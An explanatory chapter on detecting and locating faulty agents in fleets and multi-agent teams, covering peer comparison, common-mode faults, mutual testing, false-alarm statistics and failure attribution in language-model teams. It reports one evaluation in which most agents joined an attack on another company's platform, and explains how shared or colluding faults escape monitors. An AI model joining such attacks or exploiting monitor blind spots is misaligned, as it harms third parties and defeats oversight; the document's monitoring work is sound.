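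Comparing only agents in similar conditions avoids the need to fit a model. *A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines* (2019) gives the example of the motors on one train, and notes that comparing machines as they run requires no historical data. Smaller groups are a less reliable reference, though, because fewer faulty members can shift the median.

### Nineteen city buses

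Rögnvaldsson, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Self-monitoring for maintenance of vehicle fleets*, tried peer comparison on 19 city buses in Sweden for almost four years. Each bus summarised its signals once a day. For the coolant temperature, for example, the summary was a histogram of how much time the gauge had spent at each level. A central computer then checked each bus in four steps:

1. Collect a week of daily histograms from the whole fleet, up to 133 of them, and measure how much each pair differs.
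2. Set aside the histograms of the bus being checked. Among the rest, find the most central one, which has the smallest total distance to the others.
3. For each histogram that was set aside, work out what share of the other buses' histograms lie farther from the centre.
4. Average these shares over 30 days, and flag the bus if the average is too low.

For a healthy bus, the share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average should be about 0.5. The p-value is the probability that a healthy bus would have an average at least as low as the one observed. If the 30 values are independent, an average of 0.28 has a p-value of about 1 in 100,000.

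The method found a fault that the manufacturer had not anticipated. On three buses, the control unit for the cooling fan failed and the fan ran constantly at full speed. On at least two of these buses, liquid had leaked into the unit and caused a short circuit. One bus had differed from the fleet since the first months of the study, apparently without the operator noticing. Mechanics fixed the fault during a 28-day workshop visit for a gearbox problem.

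Rögnvaldsson and colleagues also tested a method that learned what was normal for each bus from its first 200 days. It raised many of its alarms between December and February, on several buses at once, because it flagged the effects of winter weather as faults. Peer comparison avoided this because all the buses were in the same weather.

But some of the buses that peer comparison flagged were probably healthy. One bus's largest deviation came during a 27-day stay in a workshop, where it was mostly indoors and warmer than the rest of the fleet. Another deviated while driving less than half the usual daily distance. A third deviated repeatedly without any matching repair to its cooling system. It ran cold and spent more time in neutral during the colder months, so the cause may have been how people drove it.

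The same can happen with software agents. An agent whose customer writes vague requests may make more tool calls than its peers, and one with a year of stored memory may behave differently from a new copy. Swapping customers between a flagged agent and a normal one helps separate these causes. If the deviation follows the customer, the task is the likely cause. If it stays with the agent, the cause is in the agent or its memory.

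### Rare behaviour in a robot swarm

Robots can also compare one another without a central computer. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes a scheme in which robots flash lights in time with their neighbours, and a robot that stops flashing reveals a fault. This finds robots that have broken down but not ones that keep flashing while they misbehave.

*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) compares robots by what they do. In the simulation, each of 20 small wheeled robots describes its neighbours with six yes-or-no features, such as whether a neighbour is moving and whether it turns when others are near. An algorithm modelled on the immune system tolerates common combinations of features and flags rare ones. To reduce false alarms, each robot bases its verdict on nine seconds of observations,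 and a decision about a neighbour requires more than five votes.

In the experiments, one robot had a fault while the other 19 worked normally. When flocking, gathering, spreading out or heading for a landmark, the swarm detected five of the seven fault types 89% of the time on average. It detected proximity sensors stuck at zero 55% of the time, and random errors in the sensor that locates other robots 32% of the time.

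Some of these faults had little or no effect on behaviour. While searching for resources and carrying them home, the robots hardly used the sensor that locates other robots, so the swarm detected that sensor's errors only 1% of the time. In a flock, the neighbours of a robot with dead proximity sensors moved out of its way, so it behaved much like the rest. Peer comparison cannot detect a fault that leaves the observed behaviour unchanged, however many peers there are.

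When no robots were faulty, the swarm accepted its members 97% to 99% of the time. The exceptions included healthy robots that started far from the flock and took 40 to 120 seconds to find it, while the others joined within 30 seconds. An error rate of 2% is tolerable with 20 robots, but in a fleet of 5,000, about 100 healthy agents would be under suspicion at any moment.

The method also handled changes of task well. For example, false alarms averaged no more than 1% when all the robots switched from flocking to heading for a landmark. A detector with a reference fixed in advance would have flagged the new behaviour as a fault. Because this method takes its reference from the swarm's current behaviour, it would probably also come to treat a fault as normal if the fault spread to most of the robots, but Tarapore and colleagues tested only one faulty robot at a time.

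### The same fault in every agent

A common-mode fault affects many agents in the same way at the same time. In the running example, suppose the true value of x is 10. The reference could be 3 too low, or all three agents could read 3 too high.

| Residual | Reference 3 too low | All agents 3 too high |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ = y₁ − g(u) | 3 | 3 |
| r₂ = y₂ − g(u) | 3 | 3 |
| r₃ = y₂ − y₁ | 0 | 0 |
| r₄ = y₃ − g(u) | 3 | 3 |
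| r₅ = y₃ − y₁ | 0 | 0 |
| r₆ = y₃ − y₂ | 0 | 0 |

The columns are identical, so neither the pattern of alarms nor the direction of the residuals can separate the two faults. An operator who relies on peer comparison alone has only r₃, r₅ and r₆, which are all zero, and will not detect the common-mode fault. Adding more copies of the agents would not help, because their readings would also agree with one another.

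Unrelated instruments are unlikely to all be faulty at once. If each of three instruments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty on a given day, the chance that all three are faulty is 1 in a billion. Copies of a trained model share their weights, and usually their instructions and tools. At the same fault rate, if one fault in ten lies in something they share, the chance that all three copies are faulty is about 1 in 10,000.

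Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that the company providing a language model can change it on its own schedule, so an agent that passed its tests yesterday may be running on different weights today. Every other agent that uses the model may change at the same time.

Copies of an agent can make the same mistake, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. In February 2024, Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Two of its robotaxis in Phoenix had hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software in both cars wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

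The misbehaving agents may also be the majority. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined an attack on another company's platform. A majority baseline would have marked the agents that did not join as unusual.

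To tell a common-mode fault from a reference error, we need another source that is affected by neither. Suppose all the agents report 13 and the reference g predicts 10. If an unrelated sensor reads 10, the agents are probably wrong, and if it reads 13, g is probably wrong.

To detect faults introduced by an update, the operator can install it on a random half of the fleet first and compare the two halves. Random selection makes the two halves' tasks similar on average. In a fleet of 5,000 agents whose readings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two halves' means has a standard deviation of 0.028. The operator could then detect a shift of 0.1, which is far too small to see in any one agent.

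### Do different language models make different mistakes?

An operator could also use models from several companies, in the hope that they fail in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

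| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. On HuggingFace, a shared architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after controlling for these factors. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

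Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead unrelated models too. But real tasks can also have tempting wrong answers, so the operator still faces the problem. Suppose two of three agents get a Helm question wrong. If their answers differ, no two of the three agree, and the operator at least knows that something is wrong. If their answers match, a majority vote flags the healthy agent as faulty. This would happen in a third of such cases if errors were random, but in 60% at the average measured rate.

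The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A different model is still a better check than another copy of the same model, but operators should measure how often the two make the same mistakes before relying on the check.

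### Agents that test one another

When two agents disagree, peer comparison does not show which one is wrong. System-level diagnosis combines the results of many tests to find out. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, developed the theory for computers made of units that can test one another. In their model, a healthy unit always gives the right verdict, while a faulty one may give any verdict. The aim is to identify every faulty unit from these verdicts when at most t units are faulty.

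Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying up to t faulty units from the units' tests of one another requires at least 2t + 1 units. With only 2t, the healthy and faulty groups can be the same size. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are healthy and agents 3 and 4 are faulty. The healthy agents pass each other and fail the faulty ones, while the faulty agents may pass each other and fail the healthy ones. The same verdicts could occur if agents 1 and 2 were the faulty pair.

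At least t other units must also test each unit. With fewer testers, a unit's testers could all be faulty, and their verdicts would not show whether the unit was faulty too.

One efficient design arranges the units in a ring, where each tests the next t. With five agents and t = 2, agent 1 tests agents 2 and 3, agent 2 tests agents 3 and 4, and so on around the ring. Suppose agents 2 and 3 are faulty. Agent 4 passes agent 5, agent 5 passes agent 1, and agent 1 fails agents 2 and 3. If agent 1 were faulty, agent 5 would also have to be faulty for passing it, and so would agent 4 for passing agent 5. That would make three faulty agents, more than the two allowed, so agent 1 is healthy and its verdicts are correct.

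Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that having 2t + 1 units and t testers for each is enough if no two units test each other. Otherwise, these two conditions are not always enough. The following arrangement meets both for t = 2 but includes pairs that test each other.

| Agent | Tested by | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | both pass |
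| 2 | 1 and 5 | both pass |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | both fail |
| 4 | 5 and 3 | both fail |
| 5 | 4 and 3 | both fail |

Agent 3 is faulty, so its test results can't be relied on. Agents 4 and 5 each report that the other is faulty, and no healthy agent outside the pair tests either of them, so the faulty agents could be 3 and 4 or 3 and 5. Having every agent test every other one would avoid this ambiguity but take 20 tests instead of 10.

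In a fleet of n = 5,000 agents with up to t = 50 faults, identifying all the faulty agents at once requires at least 250,000 tests. Preparata and colleagues also give a design that finds at least one faulty agent with n + 2t − 2 tests, which is 5,098 here. The operator can repair any agents it identifies and repeat the process.

Another way to relax the goal is to accept a candidate set. Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal (1994), in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems*, study systems that can locate up to t faulty units within a set of at most t + 1 units. That may be good enough for an operator who can inspect one extra agent.

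The theory assumes that a healthy unit always judges others correctly and that at most t units are faulty. Learned agents may violate both assumptions, because a healthy language model can misjudge another's work and a common-mode fault can make more than t agents faulty. Preparata and colleagues note that if every test around a loop passes, the units in the loop are either all healthy or all faulty. Only the limit of t faults rules out the second possibility.

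### Learned perception in a self-driving car

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) extended this theory to the software modules that an automated vehicle uses to detect what is around it. These modules produce different kinds of output, and some of the tests compare outputs from different times.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* applies the approach to Baidu's driving software, Apollo, in a simulator. Apollo has separate obstacle detectors for its camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The camera and lidar detectors are neural networks. A fourth module combines all the detections. The monitor runs three tests on each of the six pairs of modules, for a total of 18. It checks whether the two modules report the same number of obstacles, whether the positions they give for those obstacles are within 2.5 metres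 of each other, and whether they classify them as the same type.

How many simultaneous faults the monitor is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are.

| Assumption about each test | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever at least one of the two outputs is wrong | 5 |
| It may pass when both outputs are wrong | 3 |
| It may pass when only one output is wrong | 0 |

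In the second row, two detectors can make the same mistake, and that alone means the guarantee covers two fewer faults. The monitor in the third row has no guarantee, though it may still be useful.

The most accurate method learned from past examples how reliable each test was and calculated the most probable set of faults. It correctly judged whether a fault was present for 97% of the possible output faults and 83% of the possible module faults. These figures overstate how well it detects faults, because most of the possible faults are absent most of the time. In one comparison, 85% of the faults it reported were real, and it found 67% of the faults present. A simple rule that attributed every disagreement between two modules to the less trusted one identified the faulty module slightly more accurately, at 86%.

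In one simulated scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera missed it, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and for a few metres the camera and the lidar both missed it, although they used different networks and different sensors. Because they had the same fault, their outputs matched and no test failed.

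### False alarms in a fleet of 5,000

Even a low false alarm rate produces many alarms in a large fleet. Suppose an operator tests 5,000 healthy agents every hour, and each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The operator will get 5 false alarms an hour on average, or 120 a day.

Now suppose that one fault occurs per 10,000 agent-hours, and that the test detects 90% of faults in the hour they occur. The fleet has 0.5 new faults an hour, of which the test detects 0.45. The share of alarms that are real is

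0.45 / (0.45 + 5) = 8%.

An operator who removed every flagged agent from service would remove about 11 healthy agents for each faulty one.

Testing flagged agents again helps if the errors are random. A second independent test would cut false alarms from 5 an hour to 0.005, and the two tests together would detect 81% of the faults, so about 99% of the remaining alarms would be real. But an agent flagged because its customer is unusual will probably fail the second test too. If one false alarm in five has a lasting cause like this, one false alarm an hour remains, and only 29% of the remaining alarms are real.

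### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. If a monitor tests each of 5,000 agents once an hour and the acceptable chance is 5% an hour, each test can have a false alarm rate of at most 0.05/5,000, or 0.001%. False alarms would then occur in about one hour a day.

But the test also misses more faults. The table assumes Gaussian noise and a fault just large enough for the original test to detect 90% of the time.

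| False alarm rate per test | Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms an hour | Faults detected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.29 | 5 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.001% | 4.42 | 0.05 | 56% | 85% |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the average share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The operator chooses a limit q for this share, sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than k·q/n. The operator then raises an alarm for the agents with the k smallest p-values.

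With 5,000 agents and q = 10%, the limits are 0.00002 for the smallest p-value, 0.00004 for the next, then 0.00006, 0.00008 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.000005, 0.00003, 0.00005 and 0.0002, and none of the later ones is within its limit. The first three agents get an alarm. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would use a limit of 0.00002 for every agent and flag only the first.

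This procedure is most useful when many agents are faulty at once. At the fault rate above, about 60% of hours have no new fault, and any alarm in those hours is false. In those hours, the procedure limits the chance of a false alarm to 10%, as a Bonferroni correction at 10% does.

Both corrections depend on accurate p-values. In the bus study, an alarm threshold of p = 0.00001 should have produced less than one false alarm per signal in ten years across the fleet. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues warn against relying on such figures, because workshop stays and other ordinary events violate the assumptions behind them. Ten percent of the data had p-values below about 0.001, but healthy buses should have had p-values that low only 0.1% of the time. Both real faults and ordinary events that looked like faults contributed to this hundredfold difference.

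Calibration can also go wrong if it uses a different amount of data than the live test does. In a simulation with 17 agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj found that the common method of splitting the healthy data in half to set the threshold flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the highest risk category. Averages over large samples vary less than averages over small ones. If an operator sets a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate using averages of 250 runs, then applies it to averages of 10 runs, about 60% of healthy agents will exceed it. Narayanan and Nagaraj avoided the problem by using the same calculation for calibration and live monitoring.

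A jump in the number of alarms across the fleet suggests a shared cause, such as a model update, a broken tool or an error in the reference. If false alarms are independent and average 5 an hour, 15 or more in one hour should happen only about once in six months. An operator who sees that many should look for a shared cause before inspecting the agents one by one. This works if each agent has a reference outside the fleet, or if the fault reaches only some of the agents. If the reference is the fleet median and every agent shifts equally, the number of alarms does not change.

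## Finding the faulty agent in an interacting team

In an interacting team, one agent's output is another agent's input, so a fault can surface far from where it began. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact, a misrouted message or a wrong tool call can spread through later rounds of work and obscure the original cause. The agents in between may not notice the error, because a wrong value, such as a price, can look as plausible as a correct one. They do their jobs correctly on bad input, so the agent whose output raises an alarm need not be the faulty one.

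### A chain of three agents

Suppose three agents prepare a quote for two copies of an item. Agent 1 takes the item's price u and adds 5 for delivery, agent 2 doubles the result, and agent 3 subtracts a discount of 4:

y₁ = u + 5, y₂ = 2y₁, y₃ = y₂ − 4.

For a price of 10, the healthy outputs are 15, 30 and 26. In each row of the table, one agent is faulty and the final quote is 29.

| Faulty agent | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₃ − 26 | y₁ − (u + 5) | y₂ − 2y₁ | y₃ − (y₂ − 4) |
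|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 16.5 | 33 | 29 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 15 | 33 | 29 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 15 | 30 | 29 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The residual y₃ − 26 checks only the final output. It is 3 in every row, so it detects the fault but can't isolate it. The last three residuals compare each agent's output with what that agent should produce from the input it received. Only the faulty agent's residual is non-zero, because a healthy agent processes its input correctly even when that input is wrong.

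One could instead compare each output with its healthy value of 15, 30 or 26. A fault in agent 1 disturbs all three outputs, a fault in agent 2 the last two, and a fault in agent 3 only the last, so the first alarm should identify the faulty agent. But these patterns are only weakly isolating. With a threshold of 2, agent 1's error of 1.5 raises no alarm until agent 2 doubles it to 3, so agent 2 is wrongly identified as faulty. The residuals that use actual inputs also miss the error at this threshold, but they don't flag a healthy agent.

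Many teams work in loops. If agent 3's quote goes back to agent 1 for another round, a fault in any agent soon makes every output differ from its healthy value. The residuals based on actual inputs still work, provided the logs include both what each agent received and what it sent. If agent 1 sends 15 but agent 2 receives 18, both agents are healthy and the fault is in the link between them.

### Monitors that treat neighbours' signals as inputs

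Control engineers use the same idea in distributed detection, where each agent has its own monitor. The monitor models only that agent and treats signals from its neighbours as measured inputs. Khalili, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control of Uncertain Multi-Agent Systems*, design such monitors for a team that follows a leader. In simplified form, agent i obeys

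dxᵢ/dt = φᵢ(xᵢ) + uᵢ + ηᵢ + fᵢ,

where xᵢ is its state, φᵢ describes its own known dynamics, ηᵢ is the model error and fᵢ is the fault. The command uᵢ depends on the agent's own state and on the states of its neighbours. The monitor is an observer that receives the same command:

dx̂ᵢ/dt = φᵢ(xᵢ) + uᵢ + h·(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the behaviour of the residual rᵢ = xᵢ − x̂ᵢ:

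drᵢ/dt = −h·rᵢ + ηᵢ + fᵢ.

In Khalili and colleagues' scheme, a fault in a neighbouring agent does not trigger an agent's monitor, so an alarm from monitor i points to agent i. Suppose a line of vehicles is travelling at 20 metres per second when a fault slows one of them to 15. The vehicle behind it slows down too, and a monitor that compared that vehicle with its planned speed would raise an alarm. Khalili and colleagues' monitor would not, because the changed command enters both the vehicle and the observer, and the two effects cancel.

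The threshold comes from a known bound on the model error. If that bound is a constant η̄, the threshold settles at η̄/h, and a constant fault is certain to raise an alarm only if it is larger than 2η̄. The same factor of two applies to a single machine. After an alarm, the agent's monitor starts another observer for each known type of fault and rules out a type when that observer's error exceeds its threshold. Khalili and colleagues assume that each agent has at most one fault at a time.

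The cancellation depends on knowing exactly how a neighbour's signal affects the agent. In the chain, suppose that healthy agent 2 really multiplies its input by 2.2, while its monitor assumes 2. The residual is then

y₂ − 2y₁ = f₂ + 0.2·y₁.

When agent 1 is healthy and y₁ is 15, the error contributes 3 to agent 2's residual, and an operator might set the threshold at 5. If a fault in agent 1 pushes y₁ to 45, the same error contributes 9, and the monitor raises an alarm about agent 2. Agent 1's own residual is 30, so both agents appear faulty to the operator.

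A threshold of 0.2·|y₁| prevents the false alarm, but it guarantees detection of a fault in agent 2 only if the fault exceeds 0.4·|y₁|. That limit is 6 when agent 1 is healthy and 18 when it is faulty, so a fault in agent 1 makes agent 2's monitor less sensitive.

Finding the faulty agent is harder when the agents are learned, because recordings of healthy operation contain few faulty messages. A reference model fitted to those recordings has to extrapolate to predict how a healthy agent responds to a faulty message. An upstream fault can therefore expose every downstream monitor to conditions it was not calibrated for. Recording how a healthy copy of the agent responds to deliberately wrong messages would supply some of the missing data.

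### How well connected the network must be

These monitors need trustworthy readings from the agent they watch. When there are none, the other agents have to work out who is misbehaving from the values they exchange. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) studies this problem for agents that try to agree on a number. Each agent repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. The others treat whatever a misbehaving agent adds to its value as an unknown input.

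The answer depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut the network into separate parts. To identify k misbehaving agents, the network needs a connectivity of

- k + 1 if the agents are faulty but do not collude
- 2k + 1 if they may collude.

A ring has a connectivity of 2, so its members can identify one faulty agent but not a malicious one. A team with a connectivity of 5 can identify four independently faulty agents or two colluding ones. These results are generic, meaning they hold for all but special choices of the averaging weights.

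The larger number is needed, roughly, because information about a distant agent has to pass through other agents. If there are only 2k separate routes, colluding agents on k of them can supply a consistent false account, and the observer can't tell which half to believe. With one more route, the honest routes are a majority. Similarly, 2t + 1 units are needed when t of them may be faulty and the units test one another. Independent faults are easier to locate because they aren't coordinated to imitate each other's effects.

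Connectivity matters here because each agent sees only its neighbours' values. The three agents that prepared the quote form a chain, which has a connectivity of 1. The residuals still isolated every fault because the operator had a record of all the messages and knew what each agent should do with them.

Links between agents can also fail. Sharf and Zelazo (2019), in *Monitoring Link Faults in Nonlinear Diffusively-coupled Networks*, design controllers that make the network settle at a different value if a link stops working. The design can detect any number of failed links if the network's connectivity is at least 2. If the connectivity k is greater than 2, it can also isolate up to k − 2 failed links, where "isolate" means that the team still reaches its target.

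A team can check what its agents report against physical measurements between them. Vijay, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Range-based Multi-Robot Integrity Monitoring Against Cyberattacks and Faults*, compare the positions that robots report with the distances they measure to one another, and look for the smallest set of robots whose errors would explain the mismatch. Suppose four robots on a line report positions of 0, 10, 20 and 30, but the third is really at 25. Its measured distances to the others are 25, 15 and 5 instead of 20, 10 and 10. An error of 5 in the third robot's position would explain all three differences. An equal error in each of the other three robots would also explain them, so the diagnosis relies on assuming that few robots are faulty. If an attacker shifted every robot's satellite position by the same amount, all the distances would still match.

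### Defining the responsible agent and step

A log of a language-model team can contain every message, but no equation gives the right output for each input. Researchers call the task of naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run failure attribution. The usual definition is counterfactual. Suppose somebody corrects step t of a failed run and lets the team continue from there. Let S(t) be 1 if the run then succeeds and 0 if it still fails. The responsible step is

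t* = the smallest t for which S(t) = 1,

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. The definition comes from Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs published in 2025. Both Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, and Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, adopt it.

Choosing the earliest such step accounts for errors that later agents copy. If a researcher agent reports a wrong price at step 2 and an analyst agent repeats it at step 4, correcting either step would save the run. Under the definition, the fault lies at step 2 because it comes first.

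Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and they take account of each agent's role. An early mistake is not decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it. The two definitions can disagree:

| Failed run | Earliest correction that saves it | Failure becomes inevitable |
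|---|---|---|
| Researcher gives a wrong price at step 2; nobody has to check it | Researcher, step 2 | Researcher, step 2 |
| Researcher gives a wrong price at step 2; a checker approves it at step 5 | Researcher, step 2 | Checker, step 5 |
| Researcher gives a wrong price at step 2 and analyst a wrong quantity at step 3; nobody has to check them | None | Researcher, step 2 |

In the second run, the residuals from the chain would flag both agents. The researcher gave a wrong answer to a proper request, and the checker gave a wrong verdict on the price it received. Both need repair, so naming both seems more useful than using a rule to choose one.

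In the third run, correcting only the price or only the quantity leaves the other wrong. S(t) is therefore 0 at every step, and the counterfactual definition identifies no faulty agent. The other definition identifies only the researcher, leaving the analyst's fault unreported. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they look for a single decisive cause and have not shown that their method works when several small errors add up to a failure.

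"Correcting" a step also requires a reference for correct behavior. A planner agent could have prevented the first run's failure by ordering a second price lookup at step 1, although nothing was wrong with step 1. The definition gives a sensible answer only if someone already knows which steps contain errors, which is what the diagnosis is meant to find.

Finally, language models respond partly at random, so S(t) is a probability. Suppose the team succeeds 60% of the time after a correction and 40% of the time when rerun from the same point without one. The correction helps, but one successful rerun is weak evidence that it does. Reliably telling 60% from 40% takes nearly 100 reruns with the correction and nearly 100 without it.

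### What the transcript leaves out

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs labeled by human experts. Of these, 126 come from teams that the CaptainAgent system assembled automatically. The other 58 are much longer and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. When language models read the transcripts to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

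The transcripts record what each agent produced but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that, as a result, developers cannot reliably identify the faulty agent in at least 21% of the runs. Wang and colleagues describe a typical case in which the result had to be within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator dealt with this requirement at step 14, a web-browsing agent ignored it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. The orchestrator is at fault if it left the requirement out of its instructions; otherwise, the browsing agent is. A developer would need to see the message the browsing agent received to tell which.

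TraceElephant records these inputs for 220 failed runs of CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but its planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o tools for looking through the records, and then removed parts of the records.

| What the records contain | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
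| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| All of these | 66% | 30% |

The system description includes each agent's role and tools, which are needed to determine what an agent should have done with its input. Missing information reduces accuracy more in identifying the faulty step than in identifying the faulty agent. Even with complete records and the correct final answer, the method named the wrong step in seven out of ten runs. Without the answer, accuracy fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step.

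### Reconstructing how the error spread

Several methods from 2026 try to reconstruct the structure missing from the transcript before they identify the faulty step. CHIEF, by Wang and colleagues, turns the transcript into a causal graph. A language model divides the run into subtasks, summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and connects steps where one uses another's output. It then writes a short test for each subtask, with a goal, preconditions, evidence to check and criteria for success.

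CHIEF works backwards through the subtasks that fail their tests. At each suspicious step, it checks whether an earlier step explains the error. If the step had valid input but gave a wrong output, CHIEF places the fault there. Otherwise, it continues upstream. This check is the chain's residual expressed in words. For loops, CHIEF attributes the fault to the planner if the planner keeps giving the same instruction after repeated errors, and to the executing agent if the planner tries new approaches but the results stay bad. It discards errors that the team later corrected.

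The reference model here is the set of tests. The language model writes them after seeing later parts of the failed run, so a wrong assumption in the run can end up in a test, and an error that the test shares leaves no residual. Wang and colleagues also warn that the language model may invent connections between steps. On the long runs, the graph alone identified the right agent 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a single prompt containing the whole transcript. Adding the tests and the search for upstream causes raised the graph's 38% to 78%.

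EMFA, a method by Liao and colleagues, concentrates on how errors spread. It finds the step where the failure became visible, traces back through the information that step used, and then reads forward, marking where each error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress. Each search contributes at most two candidates, and a language model judges which of these, if repaired, would have made the run succeed.

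EMFA takes its criteria for success only from the user's request, so the failed run can't influence them, but a request rarely states everything a good result needs. EMFA also can't name a fault that spreads in a way other than these two or falls outside its four candidates. Its counterfactual is a language model's prediction, which nobody tests by rerunning the team.

The next table compares the two methods on Who&When when they do not know the correct answer.

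| Method | Agent, 58 long runs | Step, 58 long runs | Agent, 126 short runs | Step, 126 short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One prompt with the whole transcript | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Both methods are far better than a single prompt. The difference between them is small, at 17 (29.3%) versus 19 (32.8%) of 58 runs, and they used different language models.

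Newer models have closed much of the gap without any such structure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted Claude Opus 5 to find the fault. It named the right agent in 82% of long runs and 67% of short ones, and the right step in 36% of long runs and 51% of short ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did equally well at naming the step. The scores are consistent with test sets of only 28 long and 63 short runs, so a single long run changes a score by 3.6 percentage points, and close comparisons with CHIEF or EMFA would be unreliable. Still, part of the benefit of the more elaborate methods probably came from helping weaker models.

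### Checking a list of errors

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the type of error before the agent responsible. It turns each of 14 error types into a hypothesis, such as "an agent deviated from the task's requirements", and asks a language model whether the full transcript supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model then names an agent only for supported hypotheses. The method is meant to catch errors that no single message reveals, such as two agents working from inconsistent assumptions.

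The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the method reports. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on Who&When, the score for error types rose from 11.9% to 13.3%, but the score for naming agents fell from 55.6% to 43.3%. The highest combined score, for getting both the agent and the error type right, that any model reached with this method on Who&When was 7.4%. Training a model on labelled examples raised the combined score to 12.2% on the Aegis-Bench benchmark, which has the same types of error as the training data.

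The list of errors is the reference model, so a fault that fits none of the descriptions goes undetected, but an operator can add a description without retraining. When Qiao and colleagues left four error types out of the training data and then described them in words, the combined score for those types was 11.7%, compared with 4.0% for a model trained to predict labels directly. However, two agents can fit the same description, and the method does not identify the decisive step.

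A model can also learn from labelled failures to recognise the step responsible. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) train a network that treats evidence before and after a step separately. The earlier evidence helps to judge whether the step was wrong, and the later evidence shows its consequences. Mixing the two could confuse a fault with its effects. On a benchmark called TracerTraj, the network identified the right agent in 81% of runs and the right step in 63%, against 75% and 53% for the best earlier method. Its reference is the collection of labelled failures, and many such collections include faults that researchers injected automatically. A network may learn to recognise marks of injection that faults in the field will not have.

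### Running the task again

Spectrum analysis is named after a method for finding bugs in ordinary software. The team repeats the failed task many times, and the analysis identifies actions that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Suppose 10 of 20 reruns fail, and a certain search appears in 9 of the failures and 2 of the successes. Runs with the search then fail 82% of the time (9 of 11), and runs without it fail 11% of the time (1 of 9), so the search is a strong suspect.

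This method uses the team's successful runs as the reference, so it requires knowing which reruns succeeded. The comparison is impossible if every rerun fails or if the suspicious action occurs in every run. Two actions that always occur together cannot be isolated from each other. An action may also be common in failed runs because it is a response to the fault, as when an agent searches again after getting a bad result.

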